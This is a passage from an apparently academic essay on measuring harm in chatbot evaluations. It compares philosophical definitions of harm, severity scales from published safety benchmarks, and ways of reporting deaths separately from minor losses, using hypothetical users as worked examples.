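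This argument depends heavily on the choice of default. If the default is that each patient stays alive, the five deaths are worse than the default, and using Billy's organs would have prevented them. Leaving Billy alone then harms five people under the definition of harm that Beckers and colleagues use. To get the answer they want, they have to treat death from illness as the patients' default.

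A better objection to offsetting is that the gains and losses belong to different people. A patient who is hurt by an operation also benefits from the cure, but the user who died because of system 1 got nothing from the other users' gains. Still, an evaluator can't ignore those gains, since almost any useful product, including a vaccine, will harm someone if enough people use it. It makes sense to measure gains and losses separately and let whoever decides on the release weigh them.

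Some scoring systems let benefits partly offset harms, as Richens and colleagues do with their harm-aversion weight. In *SafetyAnalyst*, Li, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) describe an early system that lists the possible good and bad effects of answering a request, then adds them up. They chose the weights that best reproduced existing labels on 250 harmful and 250 benign requests. A benefit received 7.59% of the weight of a harm, so about 13 benefits offset one comparable harm. With this weight, system 1 would still come out ahead, at 759 − 300 = +459. Li, Pyatkin and colleagues suspect that the labels undervalued helpfulness, and caution that adding up harms and benefits isn't enough for safe decisions.

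Small gains can also disappear from the score. Beckers and colleagues suggest replacing the single default with a range, so that only outcomes below it are harms and only outcomes above it are benefits. In their example, a child's birthday present is expected to cost $15 to $20, and a present in that range neither harms nor benefits the child. If the range for a chatbot extended 2 points either side of a user's ordinary total, system 1 would benefit nobody and do 298 points of harm, while system 2 would do no harm. Ignoring 300 trivial losses seems reasonable, but the range would also ignore 300 million of them.

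### Separating deaths from distress

Deaths raise a harder version of the problem, because many people think that no number of minor harms adds up to one death. The philosopher Alastair Norcross, whom Beckers and colleagues discuss, compares one premature death, five million moderate headaches, and five million people each facing a one-in-a-million risk of dying. Most people say the death is worse than the headaches. But people accept a small risk of dying when they drive to a pharmacy for headache pills, which suggests that the headaches are worse than the risks. The risks, in turn, seem worse than the single death because they will probably kill about five people, so the three judgements form a circle.

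Beckers and colleagues reply that people imagine different risks in the two cases. People treat the risk of driving as almost 0 because driving is familiar, but they exaggerate unfamiliar risks, such as the leak of poisonous gas in another of Norcross's scenarios. This may explain the judgements, but about five people die in either case. Chatbots have gone from a novelty to an everyday tool within a few years, and a death that a chatbot causes is no less harmful now that people are used to them.

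Evaluators should report deaths separately, mainly because a combined total can hide them. An update that spares 10,000 users 0.05 points of annoyance each removes 500 points of harm, more than enough to hide an additional death that adds 300. The report should give both the number of deaths and the welfare each person lost, since a count alone has the same weakness as a fixed penalty for death.

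Even if an evaluator reports deaths separately, readers still have to compare them with smaller harms and benefits. The evaluator can make this easier by giving the break-even point. The gains from system 1 total 10,000 points, so they outweigh the death unless it counts for more than that. If the lost weeks come to 9,360 points, as they did for the 20-year-old, a reader who thinks an early death is at least 7% worse than that figure could reasonably conclude that the system did more harm than good.

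### Where a death falls on severity scales

Most evaluators have no welfare measurements, so they grade severity instead. Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, test agents that operate a computer for the user. Before the tests, judge models rate the severity of each proposed harm on a scale from 0 to 100. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) evaluates medical advice and weights mild, moderate and severe harms 1, 8 and 24. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) grades replies on a four-level scale that combines the severity of a potential harm with its likelihood.

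| Scale | Highest grade | Where a death falls |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | 100, for significant harm such as a leak of private data | Not mentioned, and at most 100 |
| *First, do NOHARM* | Severe, with a weight of 24 | Presumably severe |
| *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* | High | High, though a very unlikely death also fits "Negligible" |
| *SafetyAnalyst* | Major | Its own type of harm, probably graded "Major" |

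On the scale for computer agents, 50 means a mild, reversible disruption, such as closing an app that the user didn't need. Jones and colleagues use these ratings to choose which harms to test for, but don't add them together. If they did, two closed apps would be as bad as a data leak, and a death could be no worse than either. They instead report the share of runs that fell under each of six labels. For one agent working on operating-system tasks, 8.3% of the runs were "High" and 1.8% "Critical", a label that covers irreversible damage and data loss but doesn't mention death.

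The weights in *First, do NOHARM* came from a search for values that kept the ranking of models stable. A stable ranking is useful, but it doesn't show that a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one. User A lost 14 points from the cruel reply, and the 20-year-old lost 9,360 by dying, almost 670 times as much.

A scale that combines severity and likelihood in one grade can contradict itself. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* grades a reply "Negligible" if the harm would be minor or is extremely unlikely, and "High" if the worst possible harm is severe or if moderate harm is very likely. A reply with a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone meets both definitions. Kempermann and colleagues avoid this by having their judge rate likelihood and severity separately, each from 1 to 7. An evaluator still shouldn't multiply the two ratings, because a "virtually certain" harm gets only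 seven times the likelihood rating of one with a "negligible" chance but can be thousands of times as likely.

SafetyAnalyst scores a harmful effect by multiplying weights for the type of action that would cause it, its likelihood, its severity and how soon it would occur. The formula has no weight for the type of effect, although SafetyAnalyst lists 15 types, including death. After Li, Pyatkin and colleagues fitted the weights, every severity above "Minor" counted equally, and effects with less than a 30% chance counted for almost nothing. So a 20% chance of death barely affects the score, and a likely death counts the same as serious anxiety that is equally likely, equally soon and caused by the same kind of action.

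*A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) instead sorts harms into nine types and marks each one as actual or potential. A similar label would help chatbot evaluators separate deaths that happened from deaths that a judge model predicts. But the "Physical" type includes property damage as well as injury, so counting harms by type would count a death and a dented car as the same type of harm.

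### Definitions that use both rules

All of these totals depend on who counts as harmed, and some definitions combine bad states with comparison. In *More on the Hybrid Account of Harm*, Unruh (2024) holds that a person suffers harm if they have negative well-being or are worse off than they were at an earlier time. Each condition covers cases that the other misses. A child born with a painful condition was never better off, but has negative well-being. An exceptional athlete whose abilities decline after taking a drug may still have a good life, but a worse one than before.

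Because Unruh compares people with their own past, user C counts as harmed only if C had already reached +6 before losing half of the windfall. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg raise two further problems in *Unruh's Hybrid Account of Harm* (2023). First, the account treats temporary benefits as harmful. If a chatbot cheers someone up for an evening, for example, they are worse off the next day than they were that night. Second, the account seems not to count death as a harm, since the dead have no well-being that could be negative or lower than before. Unruh defends the account against both criticisms.

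Dalrymple and colleagues want AI systems to come with mathematical guarantees of safety, and a guarantee against harm needs a precise definition of harm. Their definition, simplified from one by Beckers and colleagues, requires both parts. The outcome must be worse than the default utility, and a different event would have to have led to a better outcome. In the table, the default utility is 300 points and, unless otherwise noted, the only alternative was no reply.

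| User | Unruh | Dalrymple and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A (cruel reply) | Harmed | Harmed |
| B (fatal advice) | Harmed, if death makes a person worse off than before | Harmed |
| C (lost half of a windfall) | Harmed, if C was already at +6 | Not harmed, unless the default is the whole windfall |
| D (warning about a symptom) | Harmed, by two weeks of fear | Not harmed, unless a gentler warning was possible |
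| E (fatal advice, would have died anyway) | Harmed, if death makes a person worse off than before | Not harmed |

Whether E counts as harmed depends on the causal test. In her doctoral thesis, Unruh argues that behaviour can be harmful either by making a difference to a person's harmed condition or by causally contributing to it. The fatal answer made no difference to whether E died that day, but it contributed to the death. Dalrymple and colleagues use a simple but-for test and say that the real definition of causation is more complicated. Under Halpern's full definition, both D and E would count as harmed.

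Dalrymple and colleagues call their definition a starting point and admit that it would be hard to apply in a realistic model of the world. For example, to guarantee that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, developers would need a very detailed model, because the effects of advice depend on many facts about the user's life. They could instead guarantee that the probability of harm stays below some limit, but the definition only distinguishes harm from no harm, so a limit of 1 in 10,000 would apply equally to a ruined evening and a death.

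### A combined report

If the five users were a system's only users, an evaluator who wanted to respect both rules could report the following.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Bad weeks that the system caused | 4, two each for A and D, with a total score of 16 |
| Welfare lost compared with the baseline | 414 points (A 14, B 300, C 100) |
| Welfare gained compared with the baseline | 226 points (D) |
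| Deaths that the system's answers caused | 2 (B and E), of which E's would have happened that evening anyway |
| Deaths that the system postponed | 1 (D's), by 80 weeks |

The net loss is 414 − 226 = 188 points. Publishing only that figure would let D's gain cancel more than half of what the other users lost.

The evaluator would also have to state the theory of welfare, the baseline, the level below which a week counts as bad, the length of the follow-up, and the causal test used to include E's death in the table. For a real system, most of the entries would be ranges. The ranges for welfare lost and gained would usually be the widest, because both depend on the baseline.
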